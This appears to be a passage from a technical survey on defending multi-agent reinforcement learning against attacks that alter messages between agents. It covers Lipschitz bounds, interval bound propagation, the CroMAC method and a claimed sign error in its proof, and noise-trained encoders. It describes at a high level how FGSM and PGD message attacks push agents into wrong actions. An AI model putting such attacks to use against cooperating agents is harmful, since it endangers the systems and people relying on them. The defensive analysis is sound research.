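In this example, replacing one message can shift the receiver's output two and a half times as far as slightly altering all eight. The same bound applies to honest messages. If only one car can see the crossing road, and the receiver's output has to shift by more than 1.0 before it stops, no honest warning from that car can make it stop. Doubling the receiver's Lipschitz constant would fix this, but it would also double the shift an attacker can cause.

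These limits can certify that a decision is safe if the preferred action's score leads by enough. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) proves that if no action's score can move by more than some amount, the choice is safe as long as the best action leads by twice that amount. The lead must be double because an attack might lower the best score and raise the runner-up. If the receiver in the example outputs action scores, a lead of just over 0.1 protects the decision when one message moves by 0.1, and a lead of just over 2 protects it when one message is replaced.

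The product rule also applies to the layers inside a network, where it can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first number in a message and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the message unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The exact constant of an ordinary deep network is NP-hard to compute, so most methods use bounds of this kind. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) derives such a bound for policies with perturbed observations and warns that it can be loose compared with the policy's true sensitivity.

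### Sums, averages and attention

In a team, one message may go to many receivers, so a bound for the whole team has to account for who receives whose messages. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, derive such a bound for a policy built from a message-passing network, in which each node of a graph repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. If every node has eight incoming and eight outgoing links, all with weight 1, their formula bounds the aggregation step's Lipschitz constant by $\sqrt{129} \approx 11.4$ for sums and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ for averages, using the 2-norm over all the nodes.

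Averaging loses much of this advantage when some nodes have many more links than others. If 100 receivers listen only to one sender, an altered message from that sender reaches all of them at full strength. The bound for averages therefore grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest number of links. Averaging also discards information, since two identical warnings have the same average as one. Detering and colleagues did not find that averages consistently outperformed sums in their experiments, and suggest this loss of expressive power as a reason. A median keeps one replaced message from pulling the result outside the range of the honest messages.

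With attention, the weight of each message depends on its contents. In the usual dot-product form, the receiver has a query vector, and each message supplies a key vector and a value vector. The receiver takes the dot product of its query with each key to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values. An attacker who changes a message's contents can therefore also change its weight.

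Suppose a receiver's query is 1 and it gets two messages with keys of 0 and values of 100 and −100. The weights are equal, so the output is 0. Raising the first key by 0.1 increases that message's weight to 0.525 and moves the output to 5.0. If the values were 1,000 and −1,000, the same change would move the output by 50. If the values are unbounded, a small change in a key can have an arbitrarily large effect, so this aggregator has no global Lipschitz constant.

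Kim and colleagues prove the general result for self-attention, in which every element of a sequence acts as query, key and value. If one element is zero, all its scores are zero and its output is the plain average of the elements. Moving that element slightly away from zero shifts the weights, and the output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the elements. That variance can be arbitrarily large, so dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any of the usual norms.

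Limiting the inputs to a fixed range restores a Lipschitz constant that depends on the range. If the values in the example are 1 and −1, raising the key by 0.1 moves the output by only 0.05. The receiver has to clip incoming messages to this range itself, because an attacker on the channel can send numbers that no encoder would produce.

Even then, the known bounds are rough. Luo and colleagues review several for self-attention. For eight inputs with a combined 2-norm of at most 1 and weight matrices of norm 1, one 2024 formula gives a constant of 144 and another from the same year gives about 11. Kim and colleagues propose a version of self-attention that scores messages by the distance between query and key and computes both with the same matrix. Its constant is finite even for unbounded inputs, and their bound in the infinity norm grows only roughly as the logarithm of the number of messages.

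### From action probabilities to lost reward

A limit on how far an attack can shift an agent's action probabilities also limits the reward it can cost. The ERNIE paper by Bukharin and colleagues contains a theorem of this kind. Let $L$ be the policy's Lipschitz constant, with the change in output measured by adding up the absolute changes in all the action probabilities. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, and an attacker moves the policy's input by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then

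$$|V^{\pi} - V^{\tilde\pi}| \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy under attack. The theorem doesn't require the environment to respond smoothly to actions.

The proof compares an attacked team with an unattacked one. At each step, the attack changes the action probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$ in total. These changes affect which states the team reaches, so after $t$ steps the probabilities of being in each state differ by at most $tL\varepsilon$. Discounting and adding up the lost reward gives

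$$\underbrace{\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, tL\varepsilon}_{\text{different states}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t} \gamma^t L\varepsilon}_{\text{different actions}} = \frac{\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is half the stated bound, so the factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for single agents in 2020, and it gives nearly the same numbers as the halved bound.

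Let $L = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If rewards are between −1 and 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$.

| Limit on the change in value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 10 | 1,000 |
| Without the factor of 2 | 5 | 500 |
| Bound of Zhang and colleagues | 4.6 | 495 |
| Counting when runs diverge | 4.1 | 144 |
| Largest difference possible | 20 | 200 |

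The theorem's bound is informative at $\gamma = 0.9$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is five times the largest possible loss. This happens because the theorem sums the changes in the state probabilities as if they could grow without limit, although two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total.

The fourth row avoids this by pairing each attacked run with an unattacked one. If the action probabilities change by a total of 0.05, the runs can be paired so that, as long as two runs have matched so far, their next actions differ with probability at most 2.5%. The probability that they have diverged by step $t$, counting from zero, is therefore at most $1 - 0.975^{t+1}$, and after they diverge their rewards differ by at most 2 per step. The result at $\gamma = 0.99$ is still weak because most runs will contain at least one changed action over a hundred steps, and the calculation has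 to assume that a single changed action can ruin the rest of the episode. This sometimes happens at a road junction, but often a car only waits one step longer than necessary.

### Applying the theorem to messages

Bukharin and colleagues state the theorem for perturbed states, but the proof uses only the change in action probabilities at each step, so it also applies when an altered message causes that change. If a receiver's action probabilities change by at most $L_m\varepsilon$ when its messages change by $\varepsilon$ and its own observation stays the same, the bound holds with $L_m$ in place of $L$.

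Averaging also lowers the limit on lost value when an attacker controls only some of the messages. Suppose $L_m = 0.5$ when an attacker moves all eight averaged messages. If the attacker controls only one, the constant is one eighth as large, and the theorem's limit at $\gamma = 0.99$ falls from 1,000 to 125, which is below the maximum of 200. The same reasoning applies when a message is replaced outright. Changing one of the eight from −1 to 1 moves the average by 0.25 and the action probabilities by at most 0.125, which limits the lost value at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 12.5 once the unnecessary factor is removed.

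A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if the team can still act well with it. Bukharin and colleagues prove that an environment with smooth rewards and transitions has a smooth policy that is close to optimal, but the constant they guarantee can be large. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, and rewards and transitions that both have a constant of 1, the theorem guarantees a policy within 1 of the optimal value with $L$ of about 277. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the resulting bound on the change in action probabilities is far above the largest possible change. Much smoother near-optimal policies may well exist, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem is also less relevant to messages, because nearby messages can have opposite meanings in a learned code.

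### Several victims, memory and relayed messages

The bound applies most directly to one attacked receiver that uses only its current inputs. When an attack reaches several receivers, the changes in their action probabilities add up. If eight agents choose their actions independently and each has $L_m = 0.5$, the probabilities of their joint actions can change by up to 0.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The limit at $\gamma = 0.9$ is then 40 even without the factor of 2, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 20. Bukharin and colleagues correctly note that their results extend to teams if one treats all the agents' states and actions as a single joint state and action. However, $L$ must then be the constant of the joint policy, which can be much larger than any one agent's.

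A receiver with memory carries the effects of old attacks forward. Suppose its memory has a constant of 1 with respect to each new message and 0.9 with respect to its own previous contents. If every message moves by $\varepsilon$, the total change in memory is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\varepsilon$$

If the 0.9 were 1.1, the bound after 20 steps would be about $57\varepsilon$ and still growing. For such a receiver, the argument about reward works only if $L_m\varepsilon$ is replaced by a bound on the effect of all the altered messages so far, because a constant measured on the latest message alone would miss most of the damage.

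Messages that agents relay to one another create the same problem across the team. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of a network with branching paths is at most the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the constants along each path. For example, let A respond to each incoming message with a constant of 0.5, and let C and D each pass on what B tells them with a constant of 0.8. B's influence on A is then limited to

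$$0.5 + (0.8 \times 0.5) + (0.8 \times 0.5) = 1.3$$

rather than the 0.5 of the direct channel. The number of paths grows very quickly in a large team, which makes the sum loose. If every path passes through one particular agent, Luo and colleagues get a tighter bound by splitting the network there and multiplying the constants of the two parts.

Detering and colleagues give the clearest picture of what repeated rounds do. In their October 2026 paper, a regulator decides how much capital to give to each bank in a simulated financial network. The messages are steps inside the regulator's own policy network, not signals between separate agents, but agents that exchange messages in rounds perform much the same calculation. A change in the initial numbers at the nodes can grow in each round by a factor of

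$$q = (\text{steepest slope of the activation}) \times (\text{aggregation constant}) \times (\text{norm of the weights})$$

and so by $q^K$ after $K$ rounds. With slopes and weight norms of 1 and eight links in each direction, three rounds multiply the change by at most 5.2 for averages and 1,465 for sums.

Their bound on the final decision also contains a factor that grows with the square root of the number of nodes. With 100 nodes, output weights of norm 1 and three rounds of averaging, the probability of any joint action changes by at most 52 times the change in the inputs. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, the bound is informative only when the total change in the inputs is less than about 0.02. The bound covers only changes to the initial numbers and to the strengths of the links, so it would need a separate term for each later round in which an attacker also alters the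 messages.

### Penalties and built-in limits

One way to reduce a receiver's Lipschitz constant during training is to add a penalty that lowers the network's sensitivity around the inputs that occur in training. For example, *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the gradient of the network that estimates the value of each state, at the states the agent visits. Combined with a search for nearby states of low value, this made agents more robust to changes in weight and friction. But an attacker may send messages far from any in the training data, where the penalty has had no direct effect on the receiver's response.

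The other approach builds the limit into the architecture, so that it holds for every input and at every point in training. Spectral normalization, the simplest version, divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does the whole network if its activation functions do. Multiplying the network's output by 10 allows a constant of 10.

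Normalizing layers in this way is safe but tends to make the network much less sensitive than the bound permits. Each layer may preserve length in one direction and shrink all the others, and the shrinking compounds over several layers. Cayley layers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A Sandwich layer limits the weights and the activation function together, so a single matrix can have a norm above 1 as long as the whole layer stays within its limit.

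These designs use the 2-norm, which suits messages less well than single observations of fixed scale. An attacker who changes each of 100 numbers by 0.1 makes a change with a 2-norm of 1, so a Lipschitz constant of 4 in the 2-norm allows the output to move by 4. Nie and colleagues built SortRL, a policy network with a constant of 1 in the infinity norm. Each unit adds biases to its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them, and computes a weighted sum with positive weights that sum to at most 1. None of these operations can increase the largest change in any number.

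SortRL networks are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning because their outputs need a correction that depends on the data, which shift as the agent learns. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary network first, then train the SortRL network to imitate its actions, with an extra loss term that increases the chosen action's lead over the others. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) also uses imitation, limits the policy's global Lipschitz constant, and proves a link between this constant and the policy's loss under a bounded attack.

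### The 2024 tests of bounded policy networks

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares several of these architectures on two tasks. In one, a policy swings a pendulum upright and balances it. This task is hard for smooth networks because the best policy switches sharply between pushing left and pushing right. A Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 still scored −157, close to the −153 of an unrestricted network, though lowering the bound to 3 harmed performance. A small attack or a delay of a tenth of a second made the unrestricted policy drop the pendulum, while the Sandwich policy with the bound of 4 kept it up.

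The other task was Pong. The table shows each network's built-in limit on the ratio of output change to input change, the largest ratio that a gradient search found, the score without an attack, and the average size of the smallest 2-norm PGD attack that made the policy lose.

| Policy network | Built-in limit | Largest ratio found | Score, no attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
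| Unrestricted | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | not tested |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

With a Lipschitz limit of 10, the Sandwich network withstood attacks more than ten times as large as the unrestricted network did, and performed almost as well without an attack. The network with spectral normalization and the same limit never learned to win. At a limit of 100, the search found almost the same sensitivity in the two designs (42.5 and 42.4), but the Sandwich network scored better and withstood an attack twice as large, so the choice of architecture evidently matters as much as the limit.

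The gain was smaller against attacks limited by the infinity norm, the usual measure for messages. The smallest winning attack grew about fivefold, from 0.38 for the unrestricted network to 2.08 for the Sandwich network with a limit of 10.

These measured results are far stronger than what the constants prove. An attack of size 200 on a network with a limit of 10 could in principle move its output by 2,000, so the limit gives no useful guarantee at that size. The attacks also aimed to change the output as much as possible at each step rather than to make the policy lose, so a better attack might have made it lose with a smaller change. The improvement over the unrestricted network is probably real, since the same pattern appeared with random noise.

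All these tests perturbed what a single agent observes. A communicating agent could limit only its sensitivity to incoming messages. For example, it could compute each action's score as $u(o) + v(m)$, where $v$ has a small Lipschitz constant and $u$ can change arbitrarily sharply with the agent's own observation $o$. Like a message-only penalty, this would leave car A's reactions to its own camera unchanged. However, A could no longer interpret a message differently depending on what it sees, unless $v$ also depended on $o$ and kept its limit on sensitivity to $m$ for every possible observation.

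The messages must also have a fixed range, because joint training could otherwise enlarge them and restore the influence that the receiver's Lipschitz bound removed.

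## Interval bounds from messages to action values

A Lipschitz constant sets one limit on how fast a network's outputs can change across a whole region of messages. Interval bound propagation instead starts from a particular message and calculates, layer by layer, how far the outputs can move under any change within the perturbation budget. CroMAC, a defence published by Yuan and colleagues as a preprint in May 2023, uses this calculation to train teams for settings where an attacker may slightly change every message.

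### One layer at a time

With a budget of $\varepsilon$ in the infinity norm, each number in the message lies in an interval with the original value at its centre and a radius of $\varepsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into new intervals:

$$\text{centre} = Wm + b, \qquad \text{radius} = |W|\,\varepsilon$$

Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, and $\varepsilon$ stands for a vector whose entries all equal $\varepsilon$. The signs of the weights don't affect the radius because the attacker can move each input in whichever direction does more harm.

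Suppose one unit in car A's receiver has weights $(0.5, -1)$ and a bias of −0.4, and car B's message is (0.6, −0.2) as before. The centre is $0.3 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the radius is $0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15$, so the unit's value lies between −0.05 and 0.25. The unit then applies a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two endpoints gives the new interval, [0, 0.25]. The next layer starts from a centre of 0.125 and a radius of 0.125.

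Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. It also doesn't depend on finding the worst attack. In their example, a network still classified a handwritten 8 correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten restarts, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same perturbation budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

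### When the best action is certain

Let $h$ be the output of that unit, and let the receiver compute $Q(\text{stop}) = 1 + 2h$ and $Q(\text{go}) = 0.8 + h$. With no attack $h = 0.1$, so the values are 1.2 and 0.9 and the car stops. The best action $a^*$ is certain if its lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every other action:

$$\underline{Q}(a^*) > \max_{a \neq a^*} \overline{Q}(a)$$

Over the interval for $h$, the value of stopping is between 1.0 and 1.5, and the value of going is between 0.8 and 1.05. These two value intervals overlap, so the test fails.

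The car is still safe because no single message makes stopping worth 1.0 and going worth 1.05. The first requires $h = 0$ and the second requires $h = 0.25$. Stopping is worth $0.2 + h$ more than going, a difference that stays between 0.2 and 0.45. Gowal and colleagues recommend bounding this difference directly, which removes the false overlap that the last layer would add.

Earlier layers still lose information in the same way. If two hidden units copy the same number from the message and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of $\pm 2\varepsilon$. After several layers of an ordinary network, the intervals may be too wide to prove anything.

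Training on the bounds can make them much tighter. Gowal and colleagues computed part of the loss with the correct class's score at its lower bound and every other class's score at its upper bound, and raised the budget gradually from zero. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on pixels between 0 and 1, the verified error rate was 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. This rate counts both images that the network misclassifies and images for which a solver can't prove that it resists attack. On small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255, the rate was still 67.96%.

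Interval bounds through a large language model would probably be too wide to use. In *Enhancing robustness of LLM-driven multi-agent systems through randomized smoothing*, Hu, Dong and colleagues instead certify consensus among LLM agents with randomized smoothing, a statistical method that uses many runs with random noise added to estimate how stable a decision is. This method doesn't require computing intervals through the model's layers.

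### How CroMAC combines messages

In CroMAC, agents send local information, such as a summary of what they have seen and done, and the receiver learns to combine it. Yuan and colleagues treat each message as a different view of the same state. A small network in the receiver turns message $j$ into a Gaussian estimate of a latent vector that describes the state, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each number in the vector. The receiver treats its own history as one more message, so in a team of $N$ agents it forms $N$ estimates.

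The product of several Gaussians is, after rescaling, another Gaussian:

$$\sigma^2 = \Big(\sum_j \frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

An estimate with a smaller variance gets more weight. If one message gives a mean of 1 with variance 1, and another gives a mean of 2 with variance 0.25, the combined mean is 1.8 and the combined variance is 0.2.

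After each update, the algorithm clips the weights of the estimating network to the range $[-C, C]$, with $C$ between 0.1 and 0.6 depending on the task. Clipping keeps $|W|$ small, which limits how far a changed message can move the network's estimate.

### Penalizing overlapping action values

The main robustness loss doesn't alter messages at all. During training, the simulator provides the true state, and another network encodes it as a latent vector $z_{\text{st}}$. The algorithm puts an interval of radius $\kappa\varepsilon$ around each number in $z_{\text{st}}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant that the designer chooses, and carries these intervals through the network that computes action values. It then adds up a loss over all agents and actions, which Yuan and colleagues adapted from RADIAL-RL, a 2021 method for single agents. For an agent that chose action $a$, each other action $y$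 contributes

$$\max\big(0,\, Q(a) - Q(y)\big)\cdot\max\big(0,\, \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a)\big)$$

The first factor is how much worse $y$ is than the chosen action, and the second is how far their intervals overlap. In the car example, the values differ by 0.3 and the intervals overlap by 0.05, so the loss is 0.015. Two actions of almost equal value add little to the loss, which is sensible because confusing them does little harm. But the loss bounds each action value separately, so it also penalizes false overlaps like the one in this example.

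The true state isn't available after deployment, so another loss trains the combined message estimate $z_{\text{msg}}$ to match $z_{\text{st}}$ by reducing the KL divergence between them. The deployed receiver feeds $z_{\text{msg}}$ into the action-value network and takes the action with the highest value.

Like a smoothness penalty, the overlap loss needs no attacked episodes. But it can hinder early learning, so Yuan and colleagues switch it on only after 0.7 to 1 million training steps.

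### What κ has to cover

If the overlap loss is zero at some state, no worse action can overtake the chosen one as long as the latent vector stays within $\kappa\varepsilon$ of $z_{\text{st}}$. That is a proof about latent vectors. To extend it to an altered message, the resulting estimate $z'_{\text{msg}}$ has to stay inside the same region, which is certain if

$$\|z'_{\text{msg}} - z_{\text{msg}}\|_\infty + \|z_{\text{msg}} - z_{\text{st}}\|_\infty \le \kappa\varepsilon$$

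The first term is the effect of the attack, and the second is the error the message estimate has even without an attack. Yuan and colleagues don't prove a bound on either term that would satisfy this condition.

A small average KL divergence doesn't limit the error at every step, and the messages may not contain enough information to reconstruct the state. Even a small divergence can correspond to an error larger than the protected radius. Two Gaussians with variance 1 and a divergence of 0.02 have means that differ by 0.2. In the slower version of Traffic Junction, the budget was 0.0005, so even with $\kappa = 10$ the protected radius would be 0.005, one fortieth of that difference. The smaller Hallway task had a budget of 0.5, which allows much larger errors.

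The clipping range bounds how far an attack can move each message's mean, but the bound is too large to justify the listed values of $\kappa$. In Hallway, the histories that agents share have 16 numbers, the estimating network has one hidden layer of 32 units, and $C = 0.1$. Changing every number by $\varepsilon$ moves a hidden unit by at most $16 \times 0.1 \times \varepsilon = 1.6\varepsilon$, and therefore a mean by at most $32 \times 0.1 \times 1.6\varepsilon = 5.12\varepsilon$. The listed $\kappa = 5$ is slightly below the required 5.12, even before allowing for any mismatch with $z_{\text{st}}$. On the StarCraft map with one scout and two fighters, the same calculation with 64 inputs, 128 hidden units and $C = 0.2$ gives about $328\varepsilon$, compared with a listed $\kappa$ of 10.

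These figures assume that every weight is at its limit, and the trained weights may be much smaller. An interval calculation with the trained weights would resolve this uncertainty. The receiver could also run the calculation after deployment, without $z_{\text{st}}$, by putting intervals of radius $\varepsilon$ around the messages it received and carrying them through to the action values. If the attacker moved each message by at most $\varepsilon$, the original messages lie inside these intervals. So if the bounds show that one action is best throughout the intervals, the receiver would have chosen that action without the attack. The receiver would have to use the mean of the combined Gaussian, because a random sample from a Gaussian has no hard limits.

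Yuan and colleagues illustrate bounds on action values for two moments in Hallway, but they don't report what share of decisions the bounds certify. That share would correspond to the verified error rate in the image experiments. Without it, CroMAC is better described as training guided by bounds than as a certified defence, although Yuan and colleagues promise guaranteed lower bounds on action values in the preprint's abstract. The journal version, *Robust cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning via multi-view message certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), still describes the message representation as approximating the certified state representation. The wording matters because, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position*, users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

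### A sign error in the bound on combined messages

The preprint includes a proof intended to bound how far an attack can move the combined estimate. The proof assumes a one-layer estimating network and works through the case of the variance. It correctly shows that the combined variance lies between $\min(\underline{z})/N$ and $\max(\overline{z})/N$, where $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$ are the lower and upper bounds on the individual variances.

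The next step writes out the gap between the largest upper bound and the smallest lower bound. Suppose the largest comes from message $j$ and row $p$ of the weight matrix, and the smallest from message $k$ and row $q$. The gap is

$$\big(W_p m_j + b_p + |W|_p\varepsilon\big) - \big(W_q m_k + b_q - |W|_q\varepsilon\big)$$

$$= W_p m_j - W_q m_k + b_p - b_q + \big(|W|_p + |W|_q\big)\varepsilon$$

Equation 12 of the preprint has $|W|_p - |W|_q$ in the last bracket. The minus sign should be a plus, because subtracting a negative term adds it. The wrong sign carries over into the stated result, which bounds the combined estimate's error by $\varepsilon$ times the constant $\| |W|_p - |W|_q \|_1 / N$.

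If the same row gives both the largest and the smallest value, this constant is zero, which would mean the attack has no effect. With the row $(0.5, -1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker can move a variance by 0.15 in either direction, so the last term should be 0.3. Correcting the sign changes the constant to $(\|W_p\|_1 + \|W_q\|_1)/N$.

The corrected constant isn't a valid bound either, because the first four terms don't shrink with $\varepsilon$. For two unattacked estimates with variances of 1 and 3, the gap divided by $N$ is 1, although the error is zero. Leaving those terms out makes the bound too small in other cases. If one of eight estimates is far more certain than the rest, the combined variance changes by almost as much as that estimate's variance, but the corrected constant allows only a quarter of that change.

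A simpler argument gives a valid bound. The combined variance rises whenever any individual variance rises, so we only need to calculate it twice, once with all the lower bounds and once with all the upper bounds. For variances in [1, 1.2] and [3, 3.2], the combined variance lies between 0.75 and about 0.87.

The combined mean matters more for the decision, but it is harder to bound because, as with attention, changing a message can change its weight. Suppose two estimates have means of 0 and 10 and variances of 1, so the combined mean is 5. Lowering the first variance to 0.9 and raising the second to 1.1 moves the combined mean to 4.5, even though the individual means stay the same. If the second mean were 100, the same change would move the combined mean by 5. Any bound therefore has to depend on how much the messages disagree as well as on their weights. The combined mean always stays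 between the lowest and highest endpoints of the individual means' intervals, which gives a valid but crude bound.

The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm never uses the stated constant. Yuan and colleagues choose $\kappa$ and $C$ by testing which values work.

### An attacked agent in Hallway

Yuan and colleagues removed CroMAC's training scheme and tested the resulting teams under FGSM attacks on Hallway, Traffic Junction, StarCraft and a food-gathering grid world. These teams did much worse than full CroMAC, even though they still combined their messages as Gaussians. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the overlap loss from that of clipping the weights.

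One episode from Hallway shows how an attack causes a failure. At the third step, agents 1 and 2 are one step from the goal and agent 3 is two steps away. Agents 1 and 2 should wait while agent 3 moves left, so that all three can enter together on the next step. Without robust training, the attack makes agent 1 move right, away from the goal. Its action values, multiplied by 100, are 1.78 for moving right, 0.23 for waiting and −505.67 for moving left. The value of moving right is only slightly higher than that of waiting, but the move leaves agent 1 too far away to enter with the others on the next step. With robust training, the agents choose the same actions with or without the attack.

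Yuan and colleagues explain this failure with a plot of the message estimates, and say that without robust training the attacked estimate falls outside its upper and lower bounds. An attack within the budget can't move the estimate outside valid interval bounds. Either the plotted bounds don't cover everything the attack can do to that network, or reducing 16 dimensions to two for the plot makes the estimate appear to be outside them. The plot is still useful for showing how far the estimate moved, but it isn't evidence of a certificate.

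Performance also depends on tuning. In the smaller Hallway, too small a $\kappa$ gave little protection, and Yuan and colleagues warn that too large a value can make the policy too smooth to be optimal. The paper's text gives 3 as the best value, but its table of settings lists 5. Both are below the 5.12 that the weight limit would require, so neither is large enough to support a proof from that limit. The best clipping limit was 0.1. Moderate changes to the loss weights also reduced performance and made training less stable.

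No proof covers the full path from message to action, so CroMAC's robustness has to be judged by attacks, like that of any other trained defence. The main tests used FGSM, and the PGD version took only three steps. In the smaller Hallway, average success fell from 91% at a budget of 0.5, the value used in the main tests, to 60% at 0.6, with large variation between runs. In 2026, Song and colleagues reported that CroMAC failed almost completely under FGSM on a StarCraft map, where its original tests had used budgets of at most 0.015. The changes in their attack were probably far larger.

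## Encoders whose messages survive small changes

Most of the defences described so far change how the receiver responds. They can do little if the encoder sends almost the same vector for a busy road and a clear one, because an attacker can then turn one message into the other within the budget. The encoder must place messages that require different actions far apart for the receiver to ignore small changes and still react to real differences.

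### How many signals fit in a range

Let a message be one number between −1 and 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An attacker can move a signal $m$ anywhere from $m - 0.1$ to $m + 0.1$. The receiver can always tell two signals apart only if their intervals don't touch, so the signals must be more than 0.2 apart. At most ten signals fit, because with eleven, at least one pair would be 0.2 apart or less.

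With $d$ numbers and the infinity norm, the limit is $10^d$ signals, or 1,000 for three numbers. The range divides into $10^d$ cubes with sides of 0.2, and each cube can hold only one signal because two in the same cube would be too close.

However, a receiver that distinguishes ten signals in one number has to respond sharply to changes in that number. Suppose two signals are 0.5 apart and require different actions. The attacker can move each signal 0.1 toward the other, so the action probabilities must switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) within the remaining gap of 0.3. The absolute changes in the probabilities add up to 2, so the receiver's Lipschitz constant is at least $2/0.3 \approx 6.7$. For signals a distance $D$ apart that the attacker can each move by $\varepsilon$, it is at least $2/(D - 2\varepsilon)$.

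| Evenly spaced signals in [−1, 1] | Distance between neighbours | Gap left at ε = 0.1 | Smallest possible constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 90 |

If a designer limits the constant to 4, signals for different actions must be at least 0.7 apart, so only three fit. With fewer signals, the team can share less information.

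Messages that should lead to the same action can be close together. If car A brakes whether another car is 40 or 41 metres away, confusing the messages for those two distances does no harm. But A's action also depends on what A sees, so the encoder has to separate two messages if A should respond to them differently in at least one situation it might face.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that if inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after any change smaller than $r$. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by $r$, and picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered input scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A change smaller than $r$ moves each score by less than 1, so the correct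 class keeps the lowest score.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier. Yang and colleagues measured four image datasets and found that, apart from a few noisy or duplicated examples, images from different classes were separated by three to seven times the usual budget. Networks trained on these images were still much less robust than the theorem shows is possible. The designer of an image classifier can't change the distances between images, but an encoder can learn to put its messages further apart.

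### Noise in the channel during training

The oldest way to get this spacing is to add random noise to messages during training, so that the receiver confuses signals that are too close and the team loses reward. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) does this in its DIAL method. During training, the channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$ to the encoder's output $m$, then applies the logistic function. After training, the sender transmits a 1 if $m$ is positive and a 0 otherwise.

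The logistic function is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If the encoder sends $m = 0$, noise of one standard deviation can move the received value from 0.50 to 0.88. If it sends $m = 10$, the same noise moves the value by less than 0.001. The encoder can therefore make the noise matter less by sending large positive or negative numbers. In one task, agents who visit a room one at a time can communicate only through a light switch, and must announce when everyone has visited. The encoder's outputs clustered around the middle of the range without noise, but split into two groups when noise was added.

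Foerster and colleagues also estimated how many signals fit. The useful range of the logistic function is about 10 wide. If signals have to be six standard deviations apart, $\sigma = 2$ requires a distance of 12, so there is room for roughly two signals. (The paper calls this two bits at one point, but two signals carry one bit, as its more careful calculation confirms.)

The noise has to be strong enough to outweigh what the team would gain from using more signals. In another task, each agent had to identify a handwritten digit that only its partner could see. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and one bit to send, the encoders used intermediate values to convey more than one bit. Rounding removed that extra information, and performance fell to about 70% of its level in training. With four bits, enough for ten digits, rounding caused no loss.

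DIAL used noise to make messages discrete, and Foerster and colleagues did not test it against an attacker. Later work kept the technique. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), for example, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to encourage discrete messages.

#### Hiding parts of a message

When messages are sequences of symbols, the distance between two messages is the number of positions in which they differ. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) trained a speaker to describe an image in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and a listener to pick that image out of a large set. The channel replaced each symbol with an "unknown" marker with probability 0.5.

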